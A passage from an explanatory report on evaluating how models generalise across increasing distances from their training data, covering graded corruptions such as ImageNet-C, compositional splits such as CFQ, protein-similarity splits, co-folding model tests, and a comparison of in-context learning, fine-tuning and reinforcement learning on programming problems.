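| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 45.0 | 33.9 | 5.9 |

T5Gemma trained on large grids did better on small grids than on large ones, which suggests that small grids are easier for it, so it is fairer to compare versions on the same test. Training on the wrong grid size lowered Qwen3's score by 17 points on small grids and 41 on large ones. The drops were 17 and 30 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, and 19 and 28 for T5Gemma. Large grids also make longer texts, so the difficulty may come from text length rather than grid size.

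*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives a geometric example of the same effect. One distribution covers a square, and the other covers only a horizontal line through its middle. Training on the whole square includes inputs like those on the line, but a classifier trained only on the line can't learn whether vertical position matters, because vertical position never changes in its training data. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) concludes that a symmetric measure can penalise a broad source for covering things that the target doesn't need.

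The direction of transfer also matters in medical data. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) reports that adapting a model from one set of chest X-rays to another generally gives a different result from adapting it the other way. Transfer tended to work better when the target was the dataset in which healthy and sick patients were easier to tell apart.

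### When the nearest source is not the best

Developers with little data for their target often train first on a similar dataset. Verbii, Killinkarov and Yafarov (2026), in *Beyond Wasserstein Proximity*, give a simple case where the most similar one is the wrong choice. Suppose Y = βX + noise in both source and target, with the same slope β. X has standard deviation 1 in the target and a in the source. The Wasserstein-2 distance between the inputs, which averages squared moves instead of plain ones, is |a − 1|. After a developer fits the slope on n source examples and adapts it to the target for a fixed number of steps, the expected extra error is proportional to

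1 / (a²(n − 2)).

With a = 3, the source is at distance 2, and the extra error is a ninth of what it would be for a source identical to the target, because more widely spread inputs give a more precise estimate of the slope. With a = 0.5, the distance is only 0.5, but the extra error is four times what it would be for an identical source.

They then tested for the effect in forecasts of how much the prices of ten cryptocurrencies would fluctuate over the next five days. For each currency, they compared models first trained on one of the three nearest currencies with models first trained on one of the three farthest. The score is the reduction in squared error as a percentage of the error from assuming that the recent past will continue. The farthest sources scored 12.5 points higher than the nearest for a plain feed-forward network (95% interval 4.5 to 23.9) and 20.9 points higher for a transformer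 (14.6 to 35.2). For the other four kinds of model, the intervals included zero.

This is weak evidence for choosing distant sources in general. The two networks that benefited were also the worst forecasters of the six. The study covers only ten currencies over one test period. Training data ranged from 87 windows for one currency to 1,062 for others, so some sources may have worked better simply because they had more data. Testing sources directly was more dependable than either rule. When Verbii and colleagues picked the three sources that had worked best in an earlier period, all six kinds of model did better on average than with randomly chosen sources.

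### Choosing a measure

A usable measure detects the changes that can affect a system's answers and ignores the rest. For a forecaster that rescales its inputs, that means comparing the shapes of the series over time, not just their levels. If the labelling rule may have changed, the measure needs labels from the target. *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (2025) proposes a score that uses labels to train a predictor on each dataset, then measures how differently the two predictors behave on the same data. The score averages the two directions, so it can't show whether transfer is easier one way than the other.

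A distance measure can be fitted too closely to the task. If an evaluator defined distance as the accuracy a system loses, the profile would be a straight line by construction and contain no information. Evaluators should therefore fix the measure before anyone sees the results it is meant to explain. Searching for a good measure afterwards is risky even with plenty of data. For each row of their table, Liu and colleagues tried about 7.9 million hand-set combinations of measures and kept the one that performed best on the datasets used for the search. On the test datasets, the chosen combinations had an average correlation of 0.291, lower than that of the Wasserstein distance alone.

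A second measure is a useful check if it has different weaknesses from the first. In the traffic study, Wasserstein-1, KS and the difference in means all ranked the LargeST-SD weekend closest to the source, but their agreement added little evidence because all three ignore time. The engineer with the street camera could measure distance both in stops of light and by the error rate of a classifier trained to tell noon photographs from later ones. If her camera compensates for the darkness so well that the classifier can hardly tell dusk from noon, good accuracy at dusk is evidence of near transfer, even though the street is ten stops darker.

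## How to build tests that span a range of distances

An evaluator who has chosen a measure of distance still needs test data at several distances. The engineer with the street camera can get this easily by taking photographs as daylight fades, but most evaluators have to create the range themselves. They can gradually corrupt the test data, distort the training data, split one set of examples into increasingly different training and test sets, or collect new cases and sort them by how closely they resemble the training data.

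Some of these methods test one finished model at every distance, while others train a new model for each distance. Retraining produces a curve that describes the training method rather than the transfer profile of any single model. This is fine for choosing between training methods, but a hospital that has already bought a diagnostic model needs to test that model without retraining it.

### Altering the test data by degrees

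*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test with graded damage. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities each, giving 75 damaged versions of every photograph. The original labels still apply, and evaluators can test a classifier on the whole set without retraining it. Evaluators can also build such a series around a single training example, for instance by rewording one question by progressively larger amounts.

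Five severities are enough to plot a rough profile for each corruption, but Hendrycks and Dietterich add the results up. If E_s is a classifier's error rate at severity s, its corruption error is

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet),

where AlexNet is a network from 2012 that serves as a baseline. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, the single score that researchers usually report.

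Adding up the error rates across severities hides how performance changes with distance. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% at the five severities, and another has 20, 20, 30, 50 and 80%. Both sets add up to 200, so the classifiers get the same score, although the second is better under mild corruption and much worse under severe corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw part of this problem. They pointed out that a classifier can have a higher mean corruption error than another even though its error rises less when the photographs are corrupted, so they defined a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean photographs. The table shows some of their results in per cent. Lower is better in every column.

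| Network | Error on clean photographs | Mean corruption error | Relative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 looks far more robust than AlexNet by the first score and slightly less robust by the second. The second score overstates AlexNet's robustness because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. Neither score shows at which severity the models lose accuracy.

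The five levels also differ in strength from one corruption to another. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, reports that Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, while shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light, does so only from severity 4.

*SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. The main weakness of altering test data is that the original label must still be right, or at least recoverable, and at some distance it no longer is. If no person could find the dog in a picture, we learn nothing about how well a classifier generalises from its failure to find it, but that failure still lowers the far end of the profile.

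Removing the unrecognisable pictures can distort the profile too. Some of the pictures that Dünkel and colleagues generated no longer showed the intended object. They first tried a common filter, which uses CLIP to check whether a picture still matches a text description of the object. It removed 90% of the bad pictures, but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to classify, so without them accuracy seemed to fall less than it really did. A filter that also compared each picture with its unshifted original removed 88% of the bad pictures and only 12% of the good ones. The resulting accuracy curve was closer to the one for hand-checked pictures.

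Changing one property of a test image can accidentally change another. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has some compression damage. ImageNet-C is a distant target only for networks that have not trained on its corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and supply four others for adjusting a model before the test.

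A test that changes only one thing may be easier than real conditions. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs that people had labelled by weather and other conditions. Its accuracy on generated pictures of bad weather stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog. Its accuracy was lower still on the real bad-weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues think this is because the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. The generated series isolates the effect of weather better, but predictions based on it would probably overestimate accuracy on a real foggy road.

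### Distorting the training data instead

An evaluator can also keep the test data fixed and move the training data away from them. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) did this in *INCONVENIENT* with 200 data tables from many fields. They wanted to imitate convenience samples, such as a single hospital's records, that are used to train models for a much wider population.

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues set aside half of each table as test data and fit a linear model to the other half. They then choose a target value for one of the model's coefficients, such as the coefficient for age in predicting a medical outcome. The target can be larger than the original (1.15 to 5 times), smaller (0.2 to 0.9 times) or opposite in sign. They score each training record by how strongly it would push the coefficient in the chosen direction, and start the distorted training set with the highest-scoring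 records. If a linear model fitted to those records misses the target, they add the next-highest records and try again, until they reach the target or run out of records.

Every record in the distorted set is real, but together they misrepresent how age relates to the outcome. Validating a model trained on them can't reveal the error, because the validation records come from the same distorted set.

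This produced about 15,500 training sets. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained seven standard methods on them, from linear models to boosted trees, and tested them on the untouched half of each table. Compared with ordinary training, average performance fell by 0.18 to 0.24 in AUC for classification and by 0.35 to 0.45 in R² for regression, depending on the method. The ranking of the methods sometimes changed. Simple methods were no safer. The R² of ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, fell from 0.524 to about 0.10.

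Two of the benchmark's three controls for severity work. One is the number of records in the first version of the training set. Starting from the top tenth lowered R² by up to 0.23, and the loss shrank steadily as the starting share grew. The other is the importance of the distorted feature. Distorting one of the most important features lowered R² by 0.18 to 0.29, while distorting one of the least important lowered it by less than 0.07.

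The third control, the size of the change in the coefficient, is an unreliable measure of distance, though it seems the most natural one. In classification, stronger amplification had no consistent effect on the loss. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues suspect side effects, because choosing records to change one coefficient also changes the others. In regression the other coefficients moved by a median of 26% to 61%, and in classification by slightly more than 100%. A training set that exaggerates the effect of age threefold may therefore differ from the population in many other ways, and those differences needn't grow as the intended change grows.

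Two further choices limit what *INCONVENIENT* can show about profiles. First, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues removed training sets that lowered performance by less than 0.1, and those where a stronger distortion did no more harm than a weaker one. (Their tests of the severity controls evidently included milder cases.) This makes the benchmark hard, but it removes the results that would show a flat stretch in a profile. It also makes the average losses larger than they would be over all the distortions. Second, they compared each distorted set with the full training half, which can be much larger, so part of the loss may come from having fewer records.

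### Keeping the parts and changing the combinations

In language tasks, an evaluator can increase distance without distorting the input by combining familiar parts in new ways. Suppose a system has learned to answer "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The evaluator can then ask "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", whose parts all appeared in the earlier questions.

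Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a measured distance in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. They wrote a program with 443 rules that generates questions about films and the people who make them, each with a matching database query. The task is to translate the question into the query. The program records every rule it uses, so they know exactly which rules produced each of the 239,357 questions in their dataset, CFQ. They call single rules *atoms* and combinations of connected rules *compounds*.

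They compare a training set with a test set by

divergence = 1 − Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k is the share of item k in the training set, q_k is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all items. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no item in common. For atoms α is 0.5, and for compounds it is 0.1.

A two-item example shows the effect of the exponent α. If the items make up 90% and 10% of the training set but 10% and 90% of the test set, the divergence is 0.40 with α = 0.5 and only 0.15 with α = 0.1. If the training set contains only the first item and the test set contains both equally often, the divergence is 0.29 with α = 0.5 and 0.46 with α = 0.1. The compound formula, which uses α = 0.1, therefore depends much more on whether a combination occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs.

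To make a split with a chosen compound divergence, a computer starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to each in turn, choosing the question that keeps the atom and compound divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and raised the compound divergence from 0 to its maximum, about 0.7, in steps of 0.1. They made at least three splits at each level and trained new models on each split. Every training set had about 96,000 questions, so the amount of training data did not vary with distance.

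They did the same with SCAN, a simpler dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump", which needs only 38 rules. The table shows average accuracy in per cent at the two ends of the range.

| Model | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
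| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a compound divergence of about 0.2 before it fell, but CFQ had no such range. Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. The difference in length between training and test examples, which researchers had often used to make hard tests, accounted for only 11% to 22%.

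The errors fit this explanation. One test question was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions that joined two verbs this way and 909 that joined two films this way, but none that did both. All the models failed on the test question. In the query Keysers and colleagues examined, the model left out whether the director edited the second film.

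These networks are small by current standards, so their accuracies are weak evidence of what language models can do now, but the method of building the test is still useful. The results also show that accuracy can differ by a factor of two or more between splits at nearly the same measured distance, presumably because some missing combinations matter more than others. The three CFQ splits with maximum divergence have distances of 0.694, 0.713 and 0.704. Accuracy on the first was between 29% and 37%. Since the average over all three was below 19% for every model, accuracy on the other two must have averaged less than 15%. An evaluator who made only one split per distance could easily mistake this variation for a bend in the profile.

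The larger limitation is that the method needs the rules behind every example. Keysers and colleagues considered using an existing set of questions that people had reworded by hand, but decided its structure would be too hard to annotate consistently.

### Removing overlap between training and test data

Biologists have no list of rules that generated their proteins, but they can measure how similar two proteins are. In *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) use this similarity in a method called SPECTRA, which produces a series of training and test sets with decreasing cross-split overlap, measured here as the share of test samples that are similar to at least one training sample.

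The method starts with a graph in which every sample is a point and a line joins any two samples that count as similar. For different proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues draw a line when two proteins match at more than 30% of positions after alignment. For variants of the same gene or protein, they draw one when two variants share at least one mutation.

A number s between 0 and 1, the *spectral parameter*, then controls how much similarity remains. The computer shuffles the samples and keeps the first. It deletes each of that sample's neighbours with probability s, then moves to the next remaining sample and repeats until the end of the list. With s = 0 it deletes nothing, and with s = 1 no two of the remaining samples are similar. Finally, it splits the remaining samples into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%).

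Ektefaie and colleagues plot performance against s and summarise the curve by the area under it. They raise s in steps of 0.05 and make three splits at each step, so one curve takes 63 splits and 63 rounds of training. This took an hour for logistic regression and five days for the largest model they fine-tuned.

They also used SPECTRA to locate existing tests on the curve. One task in TAPE, a benchmark for protein models, is to assign each protein to one of 1,195 folds, or overall shapes. The task comes with two splits, family and superfamily, named after two levels at which biologists group proteins. In the family split, 97% of the test proteins had a similar protein in the training set. In the superfamily split, 71% did, and the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower. A team that reported only the family result would have tested almost entirely on near transfer.

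Models that predict drug resistance in tuberculosis bacteria can perform similarly at one end of the range but differ at the other. For the antibiotic rifampicin, logistic regression's AUC fell from above 0.9 at s = 0 to about 0.5, the level of guessing, at s = 1. A convolutional network and ESM2, a protein language model, stayed above 0.7.

Logistic regression collapses because it has one weight for each mutation that occurred in the training data. At s = 1 the test bacteria share no mutations with the training bacteria, so the model receives the same empty input for all of them and gives them the same score. The networks take the sequence itself as input and can use the position of a mutation that was absent from the training data. Ektefaie and colleagues connect this to a failure of commercial tests for rifampicin resistance. The tests looked for a few common mutations, and doctors later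 found that they misclassified many patients in regions where other mutations were common.

Other parts of the curve are harder to interpret, because deleting samples also shrinks the dataset. Take five proteins, A to E, where each is similar only to the next one in the alphabet. With s = 0, all five remain. With s = 1, if the computer comes to B first, it deletes A and C and then keeps either D or E, leaving two proteins. If it starts with A and then C, three are left. In a real dataset with many similar samples, the loss can be much larger. The models at the far end learn from fewer examples as well as less similar ones, and either could lower their performance. For gene variants, Ektefaie and colleagues changed the procedure to avoid very small or lopsided splits, but this doesn't hold the number of training samples constant. Keysers and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the size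 of every training set. With SPECTRA, an evaluator could train a second model at each step on a random sample of the same size and compare the two.

The horizontal axis is also hard to interpret, because the parameter s is the setting of a procedure and the overlap it produces depends on the dataset. On a collection of proteins with bound drug-like molecules, 76% of test samples still had a similar training sample at s = 0.55. Ektefaie and colleagues chose s for the axis because the range of possible overlap differs between tasks. However, the midpoint of one curve may then be much further from the source than the midpoint of another. Plotting against the measured overlap would show this difference.

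As with CFQ, splits at the same setting could give different results. For the convolutional network on rifampicin, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.08 to 0.10 at settings of 0.9 and above. Ektefaie and colleagues traced some of this variation to a second shift direction that their graph had ignored. Most mutations that cause resistance lie in a stretch of 81 DNA letters, and in some splits the training mutations covered a different part of that stretch from the test mutations. The network did worse as this mismatch grew (rank correlation −0.51 at s = 0.9). ESM2 did not have this problem, possibly because it takes in 512 positions at a time, while the convolutional network takes in only 12.

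ESM2 has a different advantage, which deleting neighbours does not remove. It was pretrained on a very large collection of protein sequences. Across five tasks, its average performance along the curve was higher on tasks whose sequences overlapped more with that collection (rank correlation 0.9). So s = 1 means only that the test samples are unlike the task's own training samples, and they may still resemble sequences in ESM2's pretraining data.

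These figures come from the February 2024 preprint. Ektefaie and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that December. The summary on Zitnik Lab's *Evaluating Generalizability of Molecular AI Models* gives the same main conclusion: performance falls as overlap decreases, by an amount that depends on the task and model, and no model is best on every task.

### Sorting natural test cases by similarity

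When a model took months to train and its developers will not retrain it, an evaluator cannot test it on repeated splits of the dataset. The evaluator can still collect cases from after the training data cutoff and sort them by how similar they are to that data.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, did this for *co-folding* models, which take a protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, called a ligand, and predict the three-dimensional shape of the two together. This matters for designing drugs, most of which work by binding to a protein. The test, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems from laboratory experiments. All were released after 30 September 2021, when the training data end for the four main models, AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

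For each system, Škrinjar and colleagues looked for the most similar system in the training data. Their similarity score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the overlap between the binding pockets by the overlap between the positions and chemical features of the ligands inside them, so a training example counts as close only if a similar ligand sits in a similar way in a similar pocket. A prediction succeeds if the predicted ligand is on average less than 2 ångströms from its true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and its contacts with the protein are mostly right.

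All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. AlphaFold3 was slightly ahead of the others, but its success rate depended on similarity in much the same way.

Natural cases are not controlled, so the distant ones might be harder for reasons other than distance. Škrinjar and colleagues checked several of these. The decline remained when they kept only one example from each of 789 groups of similar systems, so a few well-studied proteins did not cause it. It also remained for pockets of different sizes, and the models showed no bias toward small or large ligands.

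Some apparently distant cases were closer to the training data than their similarity scores indicated. Many successes at low similarity involved ligands such as cofactors, helper molecules that occur in many proteins. The training data contained more than 100 molecules closely resembling these ligands, though in other pockets. Without these ligands, success fell almost in a straight line as similarity decreased.

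The score also shows why earlier tests were too easy. Developers had often treated a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matched any training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found pairs below that limit that had the same fold and pocket and held the ligand in the same way. Conversely, systems with a score of only 30 to 40 shared, on average, more than 60% of their protein sequence with the closest training system. The models usually found the right pocket even when they misplaced the ligand. They seemed unable to place a ligand in an unfamiliar position within a familiar pocket.

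Fonteyne, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, sorted cases in a similar way and found that the ranking reversed. They tested predictions for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, on 57 complexes released after 1 June 2023. Where the training data contained related complexes, co-folding models were more accurate than docking programs, which search for a position with low energy. Where it contained none, the docking program HADDOCK did better than all three co-folding models. The order of the co-folding models also changed. Boltz-2 was the most accurate on an older dataset that the models could have trained on, but AlphaFold3 did better on complexes unlike the training data. With only 57 complexes spread over four grades of similarity, the sizes of these gaps are very uncertain.

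This construction generally suffers from having too few distant cases. Evaluators can't obtain more of them on demand, and they become scarcer as the training data grow. When Škrinjar and colleagues moved the training cutoff later, the number of test systems with low similarity to the training data fell considerably.

### How an average can rise while the profile stays the same

The growth of training data can also make progress look larger than it is. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures released up to 1 June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. Škrinjar and colleagues tested both models on systems released after that date and measured how similar each system was to each model's own training data. More of the test systems had high similarity scores for Boltz-2. But Boltz-2 did not seem to do better than Boltz-1 when each was scored only on systems unlike anything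 in its own training data.

To see how this affects an average, suppose the test has 100 systems and both models succeed on 80% of near cases and 30% of far ones.

| | Near cases | Far cases | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| Newer model | 70 | 30 | 65% |

Although neither success rate has changed, the average rises by ten points because twenty systems that were far from the older model's training data are near the newer model's.

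In general, if w_k is the share of test cases at distance k and A_k is the success rate there, the average is the sum of w_k · A_k. When a new model arrives with shares w′_k and success rates A′_k, the change in the average is

Σ (w′_k − w_k) · A_k + Σ w′_k · (A′_k − A_k).

The first sum comes from the change in the mix of cases, and the second from the change in the profile. In the example, the first sum is ten points and the second is zero.

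The ten-point gain is real for someone whose proteins resemble those twenty systems, because the newer model gets more of them right. But it isn't evidence that the model generalises better, since a chemist working on a protein unlike any known structure would still succeed 30% of the time. To tell whether a new model generalises better, an evaluator has to measure the test systems' similarity to its training data again and compare success rates at equal similarity. The old "near" and "far" labels would not help, because they describe distance from the older model's training data.

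### Unfamiliar ligands in a familiar protein

One large study seems to contradict the decline in Runs N' Poses. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) determined the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. Before publishing the structures, they gave the sequence and the ligands to three co-folding models. Of the 489 ligands with good enough data, AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% within 2 ångströms of the true position, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a standard docking program placed 40%.

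For each of these ligands, Kim and colleagues found the most similar Mac1 ligand made public before the training data cutoff. Many were no more similar to their closest match than two random molecules would be to each other. Yet AlphaFold3's errors had no meaningful relation to this similarity, and it placed some of the least similar ligands to within 1 ångström.

The two studies varied different distances. In the Mac1 study, only the ligand's chemistry varied. The protein and its pocket stayed the same, and up to 326 other Mac1 structures with ligands were public before the training data ended. Runs N' Poses varied the pocket and the ligand's position in it. Škrinjar and colleagues had warned that chemical similarity misses cases where different-looking ligands bind in nearly the same way, which may well describe Mac1. Its ligands all bind in the active site and tend to form the same few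 contacts, such as stacking against one amino acid, so many of them could count as near cases by the measure used in Runs N' Poses. Scoring the 489 ligands by that measure would test this.

Boltz-2's result doesn't fit this explanation easily. The model had the latest training data and so may have had more Mac1 structures to learn from, but it did worse than the other two models, which surprised Kim and colleagues. Having similar cases in the training data evidently doesn't by itself determine how well a model does on them.

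Mac1 also changes shape when it binds certain ligands, and AlphaFold3 mostly failed to predict these changes, even though the protein was in its training data. In 19 structures, part of the protein's backbone was twisted, and AlphaFold3 predicted this for only four. In another 20, a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and it predicted none of them. Some of these shapes may be partly due to how the molecules pack in a crystal. Scoring only the ligand's position would have missed these errors, because AlphaFold3 often placed the ligand correctly in a pocket of the wrong shape.

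## How training methods for language models compare from near to far

A developer can try to improve a language model at a task by showing it a solved example, training it to imitate solutions, or letting it practise and rewarding its successes. Each method can raise a benchmark score, but the improvement may extend only to problems very similar to those the model learned from. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods by using the same 64 programming problems as learning material for each, then measuring performance at increasing distances from those problems.

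### Three ways to learn from 64 problems

The model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model that reasons at length before it answers. The problems come from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. Zhang and colleagues chose problems that the model usually got wrong but solved at least once in eight attempts.

*In-context learning* puts one solved problem in the prompt, before the problem the model has to solve. The model doesn't change. In the main version, the example is always the training problem that Zhang and colleagues paired with the test problem.

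*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce a reference solution to each of the 64 problems, including the reasoning and the Python program.

*Reinforcement learning* provides no solutions. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

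advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58, so training makes the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems it can sometimes solve.

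### One problem at five distances

One of the 64 problems is about a maze with two rows and n columns. A girl has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, while cells turn one at a time from ground to lava or back. After each change, the program must print whether she can get through. A fast solution counts the pairs of lava cells that lie in different rows and in the same or neighbouring columns, instead of searching for a path. Any such pair blocks the way, and each change affects at most three pairs.

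The test has five levels, and each keeps less of the original problem than the one before:

- **Level 0:** the maze problem itself, solved in Python.
- **Level 1:** the maze problem, solved in C++.
- **Level 2:** the same task with a new story. A trolley has to reach a depot along two parallel railway lines while segments close and reopen. The maze program solves this problem without any changes.
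- **Level 3:** a different problem from the same broad family of algorithms. The program has to find the smallest number of buses that will take someone from one city to another. This is also about routes through a network, but counting blocked pairs doesn't help.
- **Level 4:** a problem drawn at random from the same source and period. In this case it asks whether two points in a tree-shaped network have a path of exactly k steps between them after someone adds a connection.

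GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories for level 2. Gemini 3 Pro checked that each task was unchanged, then solved it without seeing the original. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that its program passed the original tests.

### Matched memorisation

Reinforcement learning took 170 training steps to reach a pass rate of 0.60 on the original problems (level 0), while fine-tuning took 900 to reach 0.61. If we compared the two models after the same number of steps, one would have learned the 64 problems better, and we couldn't tell whether it also generalised better to more distant problems. This matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, where the pass rate on level 1 was 0.34 when the model solved 41% of the original problems and 0.72 when it solved 80%.

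Zhang and colleagues therefore used *matched memorisation*. They saved copies of each model throughout training and compared copies with about the same level 0 score. In-context learning involves no training, so it has a single level 0 score, 0.65.

The fine-tuned model was trained on a solution to every problem, while the other was trained only by attempting the problems. The same 60% score may therefore reflect more recall in the fine-tuned model and more problem-solving in the other.

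### Results at about 0.6 recall

The table shows the average pass rate over eight attempts at each problem, with the highest rate on levels 1 to 4 in bold.

| Method | Level 0 | Level 1 (C++) | Level 2 (new story) | Level 3 (same family) | Level 4 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Paired example in the prompt | 0.65 | **0.57** | **0.63** | 0.17 | 0.10 |
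| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | **0.33** | **0.35** |

A developer who tested only at level 1 or level 2 would choose to put an example in the prompt, while one who tested only at level 3 or level 4 would choose reinforcement learning. The prompt example's 3-point lead at level 1 could easily be chance with 64 problems, but its lead at level 2 is 25 points. At level 4 it comes last, 12 points below the untrained model.

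Of the two methods that change the model, reinforcement learning does better than fine-tuning at all four levels in this table, so a test at any single level would have put it ahead. But a test at level 1 alone would have made fine-tuning look useful in general, because it raises the pass rate there by 17 points. It adds only 2 points at level 2 and nothing at levels 3 and 4.

The order of the methods also depends on the recall at which we compare them, so matching them at a single recall would have hidden the reversal on level 1. At a recall of about 0.4, fine-tuning reaches 0.41 on that level and reinforcement learning reaches 0.34. At a recall of about 0.7, fine-tuning reaches only 0.44, while reinforcement learning reaches 0.63.

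The example in the prompt helps only if it is the paired problem. With a randomly chosen example, the model did worse than with none at every level. For near targets (levels 0 to 2), a language model that read all 64 problem statements picked the paired one every time, and the pass rate on level 2 was 0.64. A simpler search by text similarity found the paired problem for 47.5% of level 2 problems, and the pass rate was only 0.44. Neither method found it for any level 3 problem.

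### How the fine-tuned model fails

On level 1, an average of 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs failed to compile over the course of training, compared with 5.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitating Python solutions had damaged the fine-tuned model's ability to write another language.

On level 2 the program can stay the same, but the model has to recognise the task in a new story. GPT-5.2 sorted the failed attempts by cause, and the table shows how many used the wrong kind of algorithm.

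| Model | Original story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 116 | 177 |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 172 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 | 125 |

Fine-tuning nearly halved these mistakes with the original story, but with the new one the fine-tuned model made them almost as often as the untrained model. It had apparently learned to recognise each problem by its wording. Reinforcement learning kept most of its advantage with the new story.

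The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the untrained model also makes 61 more of these errors on the new stories, although its pass rate is no lower there. Either the new stories make the right algorithm harder for any model to spot, or GPT-5.2 judged the two sets differently.

### Variants that gain near and lose far

Zhang and colleagues also tested modified versions of the three methods. The table compares the trained ones at about 0.6 recall.

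| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Self-distillation | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning with pseudocode hints | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
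| Reinforcement learning with key-idea hints | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has a solved example in its prompt. The student learns to give its own attempts the probabilities the teacher would give them. The results resemble those of in-context learning, with large gains on levels 1 and 2 but pass rates below the untrained model's on levels 3 and 4. Self-distillation and reinforcement learning are 2 points apart at level 2 and 20 points apart at level 3.

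Hints during reinforcement learning speed up training. The model reached 0.6 recall in 70 steps when the training prompts included pseudocode and in 60 when they included a short statement of the key idea, compared with 170 without hints. With hints, it did about as well on levels 1 and 2 but scored 6 to 11 points lower on levels 3 and 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the hints tie what the model learns to the particular problem.

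Richer prompts have the same limit. Adding pseudocode to the example, along with a note that the two problems have the same solution, raised the pass rate on level 2 from 64% to 80% but made no real difference on levels 3 and 4.

Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions is the exception. It matches ordinary fine-tuning on level 1 but beats it by 10 points on level 3 and 9 on level 4, coming within 4 points of reinforcement learning on both. Only 6.8% of its C++ programs failed to compile. Much of the far-transfer gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from whose solutions the model imitates rather than from imitation itself.

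### How firm the far results are

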